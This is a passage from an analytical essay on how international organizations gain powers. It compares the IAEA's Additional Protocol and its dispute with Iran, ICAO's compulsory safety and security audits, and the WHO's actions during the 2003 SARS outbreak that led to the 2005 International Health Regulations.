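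The new powers closely matched the failure that Iraq had exposed, as the functional explanation of mandate growth predicts. But IAEA staff produced the first draft, and much of it extended what they already did, as Barnett and Finnemore's account of bureaucracies would predict. The evidence does little to distinguish these explanations, because competent officials and worried governments would have wanted much the same thing.

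#### Whether the agency already had the authority

A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state, including any the state has hidden. One can therefore argue that the agency could always investigate undeclared material and that the protocol merely gave it better tools. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, disputes that the agency already had this authority, as part of a running debate with Laura Rockwood, the IAEA's former head safeguards lawyer. It criticizes the other side's accounts for showing little of what states other than the United States thought when they negotiated INFCIRC/153.

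The Brookhaven history found surprisingly little debate in the 1990s over whether the agency needed new legal authority. The secretariat and the member states either wanted explicit new authority or were willing to assume that they needed it, because the alternative was a long quarrel that might settle nothing. A single text would also keep countries from interpreting the measures differently. Some Board decisions between 1991 and 1997 suggest that the agency might have been able to apply the new measures to states that had not accepted a protocol, but this became much harder to argue once there was a separate protocol that states could accept or decline.

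Mayhew reports that some members wanted the protocol to be compulsory, while others insisted that it be voluntary to ensure the Board would approve it. States could accept demanding language in the committee because they were not yet agreeing to be bound by it. This is probably the main reason the text was so strong.

### Whether it took Iraq

The ideas behind the protocol predate the discovery in Iraq. Delegates to the NPT's 1990 review conference drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards, though the conference did not formally adopt them. Mayhew thinks it conceivable that some measures would have gone ahead without the shocks of Iraq and North Korea, but he considers the political support those shocks produced critical to the result. That seems right, because states had accepted access limited to strategic points for two decades, and the unadopted recommendations fell far short of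 giving inspectors a right to enter neighboring buildings.

States with very little nuclear material can conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the duties in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Among other limits, they had to hold less than one kilogram of plutonium and similar material and less than ten tonnes of natural uranium. Under the standard text of 1974, however, they did not have to send an initial report, and the IAEA could not inspect them, so it could not verify that they qualified. Officials had noticed the problem during Programme 93+2. The director general brought a report to the Board in May 2005, and by September the Board had approved a stricter text. No country had been caught abusing the old one. Board members discussed waiting for a problem to appear in a particular country, but chose to act on the secretariat's warning alone.

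The reform committee of 2005 to 2007 ended without agreeing on a single recommendation. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had confessed on television to running a black market in nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a new committee on safeguards, and the Board set it up in June 2005 as Committee 25. Developing countries resented the slow pace of nuclear disarmament and resisted new duties and costs. The American invasion of Iraq had soured relations, and the committee never settled on a programme of work. Mayhew contrasts it with Committee 24, which had a clear task and a draft to negotiate. He classes Committee 25 as a proactive effort, but since the discovery of Khan's network prompted it, it looks more like a failed attempt to enlarge the mandate after a crisis.

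A crisis was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. But the 2005 change closed a loophole for states with almost no nuclear industry, and Iraq had already shown that small amounts of material could matter for weapons work. No reform in the agency's quieter years came close to the protocol in scale.

The IAEA's resources did not keep pace with its added powers. According to the IAEA Bulletin, its budgets had seen almost no real growth since the late 1980s, while it took on more safeguards work in Argentina, Brazil and many former Soviet republics. It relied on outside help, including about $22 million in 1999 from the support programmes of states and regional bodies. Members also hoped that better information would let the agency drop some routine inspections.

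### Who accepted the protocol

States were slow to accept additional protocols at first. By mid-December 1999 the Board had approved 46, but only eight were in force. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Of those 144 states, 138 had comprehensive agreements. The other six appear to be the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols differ considerably from the model, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

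Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force at the end of 2024. This is a good result for a voluntary instrument. Many of these states have little or no nuclear industry, and they lack a protocol mostly because of paperwork and other priorities.

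A few states have stayed outside the Additional Protocol for political reasons. Brazil argues that states without nuclear weapons have accepted enough duties while the states with them have not disarmed. It also wants to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina has stayed out too, and both countries point to the joint agency through which they inspect each other. Egypt objects to further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a bomb if Iran did. The country gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024 but had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Syria had not accepted it either. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. The IAEA's *Status List* shows that the Board approved Algeria's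 protocol in 2004 and that Algeria signed it in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

The pattern supports the complaint that relying on consent leaves gaps where inspection matters most, with some qualifications. Brazil and Argentina are not suspects in the way Syria was, and the IAEA inspects their nuclear material in addition to their inspections of each other. A voluntary system also gives states with nothing to hide a way to show it, so refusal raises suspicion. But suspicion is much less useful than access, and a state that intends to cheat can tolerate being suspected.

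Full assurance can take time even after a state accepts an additional protocol. The IAEA draws what it calls the broader conclusion if it finds no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared activity. For 2024, it could not yet draw that conclusion for 61 states with protocols in force because its evaluations were still under way. For states without a protocol, it can conclude at most that declared material stayed in peaceful use, and it could have concluded the same about Iraq before 1991.

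### The state-level concept

After 1997 the secretariat had two sets of measures, which it combined into integrated safeguards rather than simply adding one to the other. Analysts study a state's whole nuclear programme, identify the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, and choose inspections to cover those routes. The Board accepted the framework in 2002 with little discussion. It applied only to states that had a protocol and had already received the broader conclusion. These states were to receive fewer inspections of less sensitive material.

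The secretariat later extended this approach to other states as the "state-level concept", which caused a dispute that peaked between 2012 and 2014. Critics, led by Russia, objected that officials were changing how safeguards worked without a clear decision by members, and that tailoring inspections to each country invited bias and reliance on foreign intelligence. The old method was easy to defend as fair because it treated every reactor of a given type the same. The secretariat answered that uniform inspections wasted effort on states of little concern, and that it was using only rights it already had.

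The director general issued a report in 2013 and a long supplement in 2014, which stated that the concept gave the agency no additional rights and placed no new obligations on states. The General Conference has continued to welcome those clarifications in its resolutions, as the IAEA recorded in 2025. Whether the mandate grew is debatable, because the agency's legal powers stayed the same but its officials gained discretion in deciding where to look. This change comes closest to mission creep, and it met more organized resistance than the much larger expansion of 1997, which every state could decline.

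### Iran

Iran has applied the protocol twice but never ratified it. It signed in 2003, after the exposure of secret nuclear sites, and applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. In February 2021 it stopped at the direction of its parliament, after almost three years of American "maximum pressure" sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

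The temporary access still had lasting effects. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used it to take samples at places Iran had not declared, and found traces of uranium. Iran did not explain the traces to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

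Some inspections resumed, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once but none of the bombed ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A second war began on 28 February, with new strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended for good, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He added that the agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked.

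Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency can no longer say where all of this uranium is. In a November 2026 report, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

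The lack of consent explains only part of this. Iran's comprehensive agreement already obliges it to account for declared material and let inspectors verify it, so Iran is now refusing duties it accepted half a century ago. A protocol in force would help inspectors find a secret workshop, but it would not get them into a site that Iran refuses to open. Iran calls normal safeguards "legally untenable" under attack and the threat of attack. A comprehensive agreement offers little guidance on how to inspect a site that other states may bomb again.

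Enforcement then depends on the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can veto any such measure, voted against the referral. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely.

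The agency has also never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first told it about shortly before the 2025 war. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The 1992 rule on early design information was meant to prevent this kind of surprise. Iran accepted the rule in 2003, renounced it in 2007, returned to it under the nuclear deal and stopped applying it in 2021. The agency maintains that no state can suspend the rule on its own.

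## Growth by vote of the members: ICAO's compulsory audits

The IAEA has spent nearly three decades asking governments, one at a time, to accept wider inspections. ICAO's audits reached more states in much less time. In 1998 its Assembly, where every member has a vote, decided that ICAO should audit how well each member supervised aviation safety, and by mid-2004 auditors had examined 181 states. After September 11, ICAO added a security audit programme, which had also reached 181 states by 2007.

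ICAO's safety and security audits are both compulsory, meaning that the members decided collectively that every member must have its compliance examined. Only the security audits followed a crisis. The safety audits grew out of years of accidents and complaints rather than a single event, so comparing the two programmes gives some idea of what a crisis adds.

### Standards that nobody checked

Article 37 of ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, empowers the organization to adopt international standards and recommended practices (Blumenkron, 2009, *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*). ICAO publishes them as annexes to the treaty. The 19 current annexes cover matters from pilots' licences to accident investigation.

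ICAO's 36-state Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's members register disapproval. In 1998 the Council's president, Assad Kotaite, told Graham Warwick of Flight International that members had never disapproved one. But a state that can't or won't comply with a standard only has to notify ICAO of how its own rules differ.

Under the convention, a member must accept the licences and airworthiness certificates that another member issues, provided the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards. For decades governments mostly trusted one another to meet them. Until 1991 the US Department of Transportation accepted a licence from a foreign airline's home government as evidence that the airline could operate safely. According to the GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the department in effect assumed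 that every signatory complied with the convention.

The convention required the Council to report infractions to the members, but it gave ICAO no inspectors to find them. ICAO couldn't rely on states to report on themselves either. Its follow-up to the first audits identified 36 states that were making little progress, and 35 of them had no system for notifying ICAO of differences from its standards. Governments also had a reason not to inspect one another's airlines too closely. American officials told the GAO that they avoided thorough in-flight checks of foreign airlines partly because other governments might then want to check American airlines the same way.

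### The United States begins checking foreign regulators

Fatal accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s, and growing traffic could lead to still more. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel on its way into New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. At a hearing in June 1991, the chairman of a House subcommittee questioned whether foreign governments could supervise the airlines that flew to the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, announced at the same hearing that it would check whether they could.

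Of the first 15 countries the FAA assessed, nine fell short of ICAO's standards. The deficiencies included having no inspectors and no aviation regulations. The Department of Transportation stopped approving new airlines from those countries. Airlines that already had American licences could keep flying, because the FAA considered their safety records established and feared that foreign governments would retaliate against US carriers.

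After trial visits to twelve countries, the FAA made the programme permanent in August 1992, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*. The legal basis was the Chicago Convention. Under Article 6, an airline may not run a scheduled international service into a country without that country's permission. The FAA gave permission only if a competent regulator supervised the airline in line with ICAO standards. *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994) announced a policy change governing how the FAA would publish the results.

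A single government, the United States, was now enforcing ICAO's standards, and it chose which countries to check. The FAA visited a country when one of its airlines applied to fly to the United States, and the GAO complained that this left out countries whose airlines were already flying there with serious safety problems. In 1998, according to FlightGlobal, 35 European governments started their own scheme, a shared database of foreign aircraft and airlines that broke the rules.

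### From voluntary visits to a unanimous Assembly

Delegates to ICAO's 1992 Assembly raised the problem of weak national supervision, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, an encyclopedia article. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* starts its account in 1995, when some states objected that ICAO had no way to ensure that members met their obligations. The organization responded with voluntary assessments, funded by donations from members. They covered only three annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and only the assessed state saw the results.

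ICAO carried out 67 assessments in two years and found a worldwide problem. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and made 38 recommendations, including one to make the audits compulsory. They reasoned that ICAO could examine every state by the same method if the regular budget paid for the audits and every state had to undergo one.

In October 1998 the Assembly endorsed by consensus "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonised safety audits" of all 185 members. Kotaite told Warwick that nobody had questioned the budget of $5 million over three years. He also said ICAO itself had begun the move to make the audits compulsory. Auditors started work in March 1999.

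ICAO's auditors found that the American assessments had not exaggerated the problems. According to ICAO (2004), a progress report to the Assembly, 52 percent of the audited states had problems with their aviation laws and regulations, and 51 percent with the organization or staffing of their aviation authorities. About two in five lacked adequate requirements for certifying airlines. Only eight of the 181 states failed to submit a plan for correcting the problems.

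In 2001 the Assembly voted to extend the audits to air traffic services and airports, and in 2004 it widened them again. From 2005 they covered every annex with safety provisions, according to ICAO. The organization argued that members had accepted the wider scope in principle from the start, because the 1998 resolution spoke of "safety audits" without limiting them to particular fields. That reading is generous, but ICAO put each extension to the members instead of relying on it.

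### Security from Annex 17 to September 11

ICAO had no set of security standards until hijacking became common in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1973 its members tried and failed to agree on sanctions against states that sheltered hijackers. In 1974 the Council adopted Annex 17, which set standards for protecting aircraft and airports. As with every other annex, ICAO left members to apply the standards.

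On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In 1989 ICAO set up an assistance scheme under which its experts evaluated airport security in states that invited them. The evaluations revealed "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide", according to ICAO's history of the security audits. ICAO therefore knew before September 11 that many members were not applying Annex 17, but it still had no compulsory way to check them.

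The 2001 Assembly, which ICAO had scheduled years earlier, opened two weeks after the September 11 attacks. Members adopted Resolution A33-1, a declaration on the misuse of civil aircraft as weapons. In it, they told the Council and the secretary general to consider creating a programme of security audits, and to call a conference of ministers as soon as possible. Flight International reported at the time that the proposed system would copy ICAO's existing safety audits.

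The conference met in Montreal on 19 and 20 February 2002. Stimpson, the American representative to ICAO, wrote in *Meeting the Global Challenges* (2004) that more than 700 delegates from 154 states attended. The delegates endorsed a plan of action with compulsory audits at its centre. Monica Dobie reported for a security trade magazine that the plan would cost at least $17.1 million, of which ICAO hoped to raise about $15.7 million through voluntary pledges. The United States offered $1.5 million for the first year. The Council adopted the plan in June, and ICAO created an audit unit in July. Auditors began the first security audit in November, at Entebbe in Uganda.

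In March 2004 alone, auditors worked at the main airports of Cuba, Israel, Libya and Syria. Israel and Syria would have been very unlikely to let in each other's inspectors. By the end of the first round in 2007, ICAO had audited 181 member states. ICAO said it left out nine others because the United Nations considered them too dangerous to visit.

Members had given ICAO the new task of auditing in a moment of alarm, and within three years it was struggling to pay for the audits. In July 2004 it told the Assembly that it had not yet secured funding for the whole round (ICAO 2004). It had also dropped proposals to pay for part of the programme from its regular budget for 2005 to 2007, because its finances were poor.

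### What the auditors examine

A safety audit tests a government's ability to supervise aviation. It does not inspect the country's airlines one by one. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. If they can't find enough evidence of compliance, they mark the question unsatisfactory. The state's overall score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

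$$\text{effective implementation} = \frac{\text{satisfactory questions}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100$$

A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so a state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions would score 70 percent. A country that builds no aircraft can leave out the questions on aircraft design. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of supervision. The averages below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* and cover 159 states.

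| Element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

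The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 percent over the decade. It reached 69.8 percent in 2025, according to Aviación al Día, and 70.4 percent according to a Nigerian comparison in April 2026.

Security auditors look at airports as well as the government. In the first round, a team of four typically spent eight days in a country, examining national laws and procedures and then checking security measures at one or more major airports. ICAO aimed to send its report within 60 days, and the state then had another 60 days to submit a plan of correction.

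#### Who sees the results

States have gradually agreed to show more of their safety results. From 1999, all members received a summary of each audit. After the 2004 Assembly, members could see the full report and the public could see a summary. Anyone can now compare countries' scores on ICAO's website.

Auditors sometimes find a deficiency too urgent to leave to an ordinary plan of correction. In 2007 members asked for a procedure for these "significant safety concerns". ICAO tells the state to fix the problem immediately and informs all the other members if it doesn't. In 2010 the Assembly told the Council to find a way of informing the public too. A concern of this kind means that the government isn't supervising airlines or airports well enough to ensure that they meet the standards. It doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe, as ICAO's *Safety audit results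 USOAP interactive viewer* points out.

Security results have stayed much more private, because a detailed list of an airport's weaknesses would help an attacker. In the first round, ICAO gave the report only to the audited state and told other members which countries and airports it had visited, so that they could ask those countries for the results. Governments may publish their own scores, and they tend to prefer publishing good ones. India announced that it had scored 99.25 percent, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *ICAO Safety Audit rates India 99.25% compliant* (2016). In 2025 auditors identified eight new significant security concerns and one new safety concern, and states resolved three of the security concerns, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*.

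#### Continuous monitoring

From 2005 to 2010 ICAO carried out about 40 safety audits a year, enough to reach every member once. Members then approved a different approach, which took full effect in 2013 after a two-year transition. States now report online between visits, and ICAO chooses where to send auditors based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems. It can also send a smaller team, or review documents from Montreal, to confirm that a state has corrected a deficiency.

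This choice of targets resembles the IAEA's state-level concept, but it caused less trouble, probably because the Assembly had approved it and the questions stayed the same for every member. It also reduces the number of full audits. ICAO completed 15 safety audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need almost 13 years to audit all 193 members. Some scores are therefore old. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the new head of the audit office, Serkan Simitcioglu, sees a "clear need" to consider time limits for audit results, but ICAO has not decided.

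### In what sense the audits are compulsory

ICAO has no right to enter a country against its government's wishes. Before an audit, the state signs a memorandum of understanding that sets out the terms. For the safety programme, the Council approved a standard text that states had to sign without changes. But ICAO's 2004 draft resolution on the security audits only "urges" members to sign and to accept the dates ICAO proposes. Dobie likewise noted in a report on the 2002 conference that experts would need the state's permission.

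States can also ask for delays. ICAO postponed ten safety activities at governments' request between 2022 and 2024, and it recorded seven more postponements in 2025, when it completed only 20 activities. Yet outright refusal seems very rare. At the end of 2024, only six members had never had a safety audit: three small island states (Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu) and three countries with recent wars (Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen).

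The vote made the audits compulsory mainly by making a refusal stand out. When assessments were voluntary, a government that did not ask for one attracted no attention. After 1998 ICAO set the schedule, and a government that refused would have been an exception among nearly 190 members that had agreed to be audited. Refusing would also have gained it little, because the audits test duties it already had under the convention.

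An ICAO audit is also much less demanding for a state than the IAEA's protocol. The auditors give months of notice and have no right to enter a building at two hours' notice. They mostly check whether a government has hired enough inspectors and written the necessary procedures, and only occasionally look for something it wants to hide. It is impressive that nearly every state has accepted the audits, but the same method might not have worked for nuclear inspections.

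#### What enforces the findings

ICAO can't fine a state or ground its airlines, but other governments can refuse to accept airworthiness certificates from a state that falls below the minimum standards, and Article 6 lets them refuse its scheduled flights. A published audit gives their regulators evidence for doing so. Blumenkron calls this "quasi-enforcement" and thinks other organizations could learn from it.

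She also warns that governments could misuse the findings for economic or political advantage, for instance by shutting out a competitor's airline. The 1998 Assembly had the same worry and urged members to use the results only for safety. Kotaite disliked sanctions. He argued that boycotting a country would not make its airspace safer and that most governments that fell short lacked money, information or suitable laws.

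ICAO's follow-up visits largely support his view. By July 2004 about a quarter of the states it had revisited had not made the progress it expected. ICAO judged that most of them lacked resources and very few lacked political will. It may be too polite about its members, but the details are plausible. Of the 36 states in this group, 34 had acute difficulty recruiting qualified staff and could not match airline pay. Publishing a poor score does little for a government in that position unless somebody also helps it hire inspectors.

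Enforcement is therefore uneven. A government whose airlines want to fly to New York or Paris has a strong reason to correct its failings, while one with no such airlines has much less to lose. There is less outside pressure over security because other governments see less of the audit results. ICAO even left several states out of its follow-up visits after the first round of security audits because they had produced no correction plan or had made too little progress with it.

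### American pressure, a ready model and the shock of 2001

American pressure probably mattered a great deal to the safety audits. By 1997 many governments knew that the FAA might assess them against ICAO's standards and block their new airlines if they failed. An ICAO audit would apply those standards to every member, including the United States, using a method all members had approved. It also came with an offer of technical help. Like the FAA's programme, ICAO's judged the national regulator rather than the airline.

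However, the evidence for this is mostly timing and resemblance, which don't establish why delegates voted as they did. Kotaite's claim that ICAO took the initiative supports Barnett and Finnemore's view of how bureaucracies grow. The organization ran voluntary assessments, found that the problem was widespread and concluded that it needed to assess every member. The two explanations are compatible, since a staff proposal is more likely to succeed if governments dislike the alternative.

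In 1998, ICAO's members created a strong power, compulsory safety audits, without a sudden crisis. A rise in accidents over a decade is serious, but it is gradual. The case counts against the idea that mandates grow mostly in short bursts after shocks.

The security audits followed a shock, but Lockerbie suggests that a shock was not enough. That bombing led to evaluations by invitation, and compulsory audits came thirteen years later. By October 2001 ICAO had completed 171 safety audits, so most governments had already come through one and knew what it involved. The security programme took its principles from the safety programme and added confidentiality. This helps explain why the first security audit began 14 months after September 11, while the safety audits began more than six years after delegates first raised the problem.

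The September 11 attacks also killed about eleven times as many people as Lockerbie and struck ICAO's most powerful member on its own territory. Governments might therefore have accepted compulsory audits in 2001 even without a model, though surely not as quickly.

ICAO probably would not have audited security in the 2000s without the attacks of September 2001, though its safety audits probably determined how it did so. ICAO's own histories mention no proposal for compulsory security audits before that month, even though the voluntary evaluations had already exposed the shortfall. Security audits might still have come without the attacks. The same Assembly that adopted Resolution A33-1 extended the safety audits to two more annexes, and ICAO could have added Annex 17, which covers security, a few years later.

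The functional explanation fits this case less well than it fit the IAEA. The hijackers of September 11 boarded domestic flights in the United States, and ICAO's security standards at the time applied to international ones. Checking whether Uganda or Bolivia complied with Annex 17 would not have stopped them. The December 2001 amendment on domestic flights and cockpit doors addressed that gap, but the audits responded to a wider worry that airports everywhere were vulnerable. The audits were also the remedy ICAO had ready, which fits the view that a crisis creates an opening for existing solutions, whether or not they closely match the failure.

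### Whether the audits made flying safer

States tend to improve after audits. ICAO compared the latest and previous results for 89 repeat audits over the decade to 2024. Scores rose in 50, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. More recently, Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.2 percent in a 2023 audit to 91.5 percent after a visit in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026).

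These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. ICAO chooses where to send its auditors, so the states it revisits are not a random sample, and a government that knows the questions in advance can learn to answer them. Scores have also improved most where a government can make progress through hiring, training and paperwork. In Western and Central Africa, the average score in 2024 was 82.6 percent for aviation law but only 35.7 percent for resolving safety problems.

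ICAO has also tried to estimate the audits' effect on accidents. It applied the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years and compared the result with the actual number of accidents, which was far lower. Using the lowest rate was cautious, but the comparison assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits. That is very unlikely, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved in those years. ICAO attributes the decline to the audits together with better technology and other measures.

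A more convincing study would compare accident rates in countries that improved sharply after an audit with rates in similar countries that didn't. This would be difficult because fatal accidents are now so rare that many countries go years without one. Attacks on aircraft are rarer still, and outside researchers can't match them against security results as long as most of those results stay confidential. Follow-up visits showed that states had corrected many of the failings found in the first round of security audits, but no one knows how many attacks this prevented.

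## Action first and authority later: the WHO during SARS

ICAO's members voted for compulsory audits before the audits began. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO staff acted first, and governments wrote the authority for those actions into law two years later.

An executive head acts beyond formal authority by taking a step that neither the founding treaty nor any decision of the members permits. Using discretion means making a choice that the rules allow. Hans Blix used discretion when he requested a special inspection in North Korea, since the IAEA's agreement with that country already provided for one. A government that dislikes a discretionary choice has to argue that it was a bad one, but it can object to an unauthorized step without discussing the merits.

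Few cases of an organization acting without authority are clear-cut, because founding treaties describe tasks so broadly that a lawyer can often find a phrase to cover a step already taken. One clear case dates from 1970, when the WHO's director-general published news of a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the government had not reported. He conceded that the organization's rules did not support him (Fidler, 2005, *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*). Members changed those rules 35 years later.

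### Rules for three old diseases

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 1951 under an earlier name, originally covered six diseases. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained, the same three that European governments had discussed at the first international sanitary conference in 1851.

A state had to report outbreaks of these diseases, and in return the regulations limited the restrictions that other states could impose on its trade and travellers. Governments routinely broke both rules. Some hid outbreaks to protect their trade, and others imposed restrictions with no medical basis. The WHO could act only on outbreak reports from the affected government, so a government could block a response by not reporting. In the 1980s officials considered adding AIDS to the list and decided against it, partly because governments weren't reporting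 the diseases already on it.

In May 1995 the Assembly told the director-general to revise the regulations. Under a draft of January 1998, states would have reported groups of symptoms instead of named diseases. One group was acute respiratory syndrome, which would have included SARS. The WHO tested this approach in several countries but had abandoned it by early 2001, because reporting proved difficult and a group of symptoms doesn't point to any particular control measure. Staff then proposed that states report every public health risk of urgent international concern. This proposal covered chemical and radiological hazards too, which raised questions about overlap with trade law. The target date for the revision slipped from 1998 to 1999, 2000, 2003 and then 2004.

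The staff acted before the new rules were in place. In 1997 they set up an informal network to find and check reports of outbreaks, including reports on the internet, and in 2000 they formalized it as the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. Between January 1998 and March 2002 they used it to investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries, including outbreaks of diseases the old regulations did not cover, such as meningitis and anthrax. WHO officials sometimes claimed that those regulations provided the legal basis for this work, but Fidler considers that claim legally wrong. He also suggests that the network's success made revising the regulations seem less urgent.

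### March and April 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral pneumonia that first appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. The Chinese government initially withheld information about the outbreak, according to The BMJ's *Global health disruptors* (2018), but the WHO soon heard of it from other sources. Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, linked a cluster of sick hospital workers there to the illness in Guangdong and alerted the organization around 10 March 2003.

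The director-general was Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway. On 12 March the WHO issued a global alert and advised isolating patients and protecting hospital staff. It issued emergency travel advice on 15 March, when Brundtland called SARS "a worldwide health threat", according to *WHO's to blame for the SARS panic?* (2003), a critical commentary in Spiked.

In April the WHO went further and advised people to put off travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. On 23 April it added Toronto, Beijing and Shanxi province. Within hours the government of Nova Scotia told people to avoid unnecessary trips to Toronto, but the province's health minister withdrew that warning the same day, after speaking with federal and Ontario officials. The WHO also publicly criticized China for suppressing information, although it did not normally criticize its members openly.

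#### How far Brundtland exceeded her authority

The global alert is the easiest of these steps to defend. The WHO's constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work", and telling doctors how to handle a new infection falls well within that role. The Assembly had endorsed the use of unofficial reports in a resolution of May 2001 (Fidler, 2004, *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*), though the regulations themselves had not changed. Criticizing China broke with custom more than with any written rule.

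The travel warnings had the weakest basis. The constitution allows recommendations on any matter within the organization's competence, but, as Isasi and Nguyen note in *The Global Governance of Infectious Diseases*, it gives that power to the Assembly. The staff had advised governments for years without much complaint, but some of that advice had urged them to restrict less. In 1998, for example, the director-general called bans on food imports an inappropriate way to fight cholera. In 2003 the WHO told the public to stay away from cities in its own member states, which no member had ever authorized it to do.

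Scholars disagree about how serious this was. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report three readings: a narrow transgression, a major case of "slack" by an agent that had escaped its members' control, and a lawful act if one interprets the constitution by its purposes. The last reading has some force, because the International Court of Justice lets an organization claim powers it needs for a task it already has, and controlling epidemics is the WHO's task. But that reasoning supports a power held by the organization as a whole, and does not show that the director-general could use it without asking the members.

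### How governments reacted

The affected governments protested in public but worked to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings, because the warnings were keeping visitors away and reducing trade. Brundtland could not order anyone to stay at home, but her advice worked because travellers believed it.

Ministers from 192 countries attended the Assembly in Geneva in May. The Washington Times (2003) reported that SARS had by then infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 700, and described Brundtland as the "departing" head of the WHO. She may have found it easier to offend governments because she did not need their votes for another term.

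The ministers could have reprimanded her, but they supported the WHO's response, again approved the use of unofficial reports, and told the secretariat to finish the new regulations for the 2005 Assembly. The secretariat also argued its own case. In publications from 2003 and 2004, it presented SARS as the model of a new kind of threat and its own conduct as the reason the disease had been contained.

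### From practice to law

The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005. WHO officials said that they largely reflected informal procedures from recent years, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005). The match with 2003 is close:

| What the WHO did during SARS | The rule from 2005 |
|---|---|
| Responded to a disease that was on no list | The regulations apply to any illness that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source" |
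| Used reports that did not come from governments | The WHO may use such reports, but must first ask the affected state to verify them |
| Issued a global alert | The director-general may declare a "public health emergency of international concern" |
| Advised against travel to named places | The director-general issues temporary recommendations in an emergency, which are not binding |
| Criticized a government for hiding an outbreak | The WHO may inform other states if a government refuses to collaborate and the size of the risk justifies it |

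The wide scope was hard to negotiate. The United States wanted an explicit duty to share information about suspected deliberate releases of biological, chemical or radioactive agents. Brazil and Iran, among others, opposed such an article, and some delegates feared that the WHO would be drawn into arms control. The final text does not mention weapons, but it covers deliberate releases because it applies to illness regardless of cause.

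States also took on a much broader duty to notify. They must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event they work through four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
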